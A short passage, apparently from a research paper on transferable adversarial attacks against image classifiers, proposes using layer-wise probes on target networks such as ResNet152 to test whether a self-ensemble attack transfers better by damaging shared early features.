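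The early-damage explanation concerns the target's layers, so measurements on the surrogate can't settle it. Testing it would require probes like Fort and Lakshminarayanan's on the layers of ResNet152 and other targets. A researcher could take images on which both the plain attack and the self-ensemble succeed, and compare how early in the target the probes stop predicting the correct class. If this happened at the same depth under both attacks, damage to shared early features would be an unlikely reason for the better transfer.
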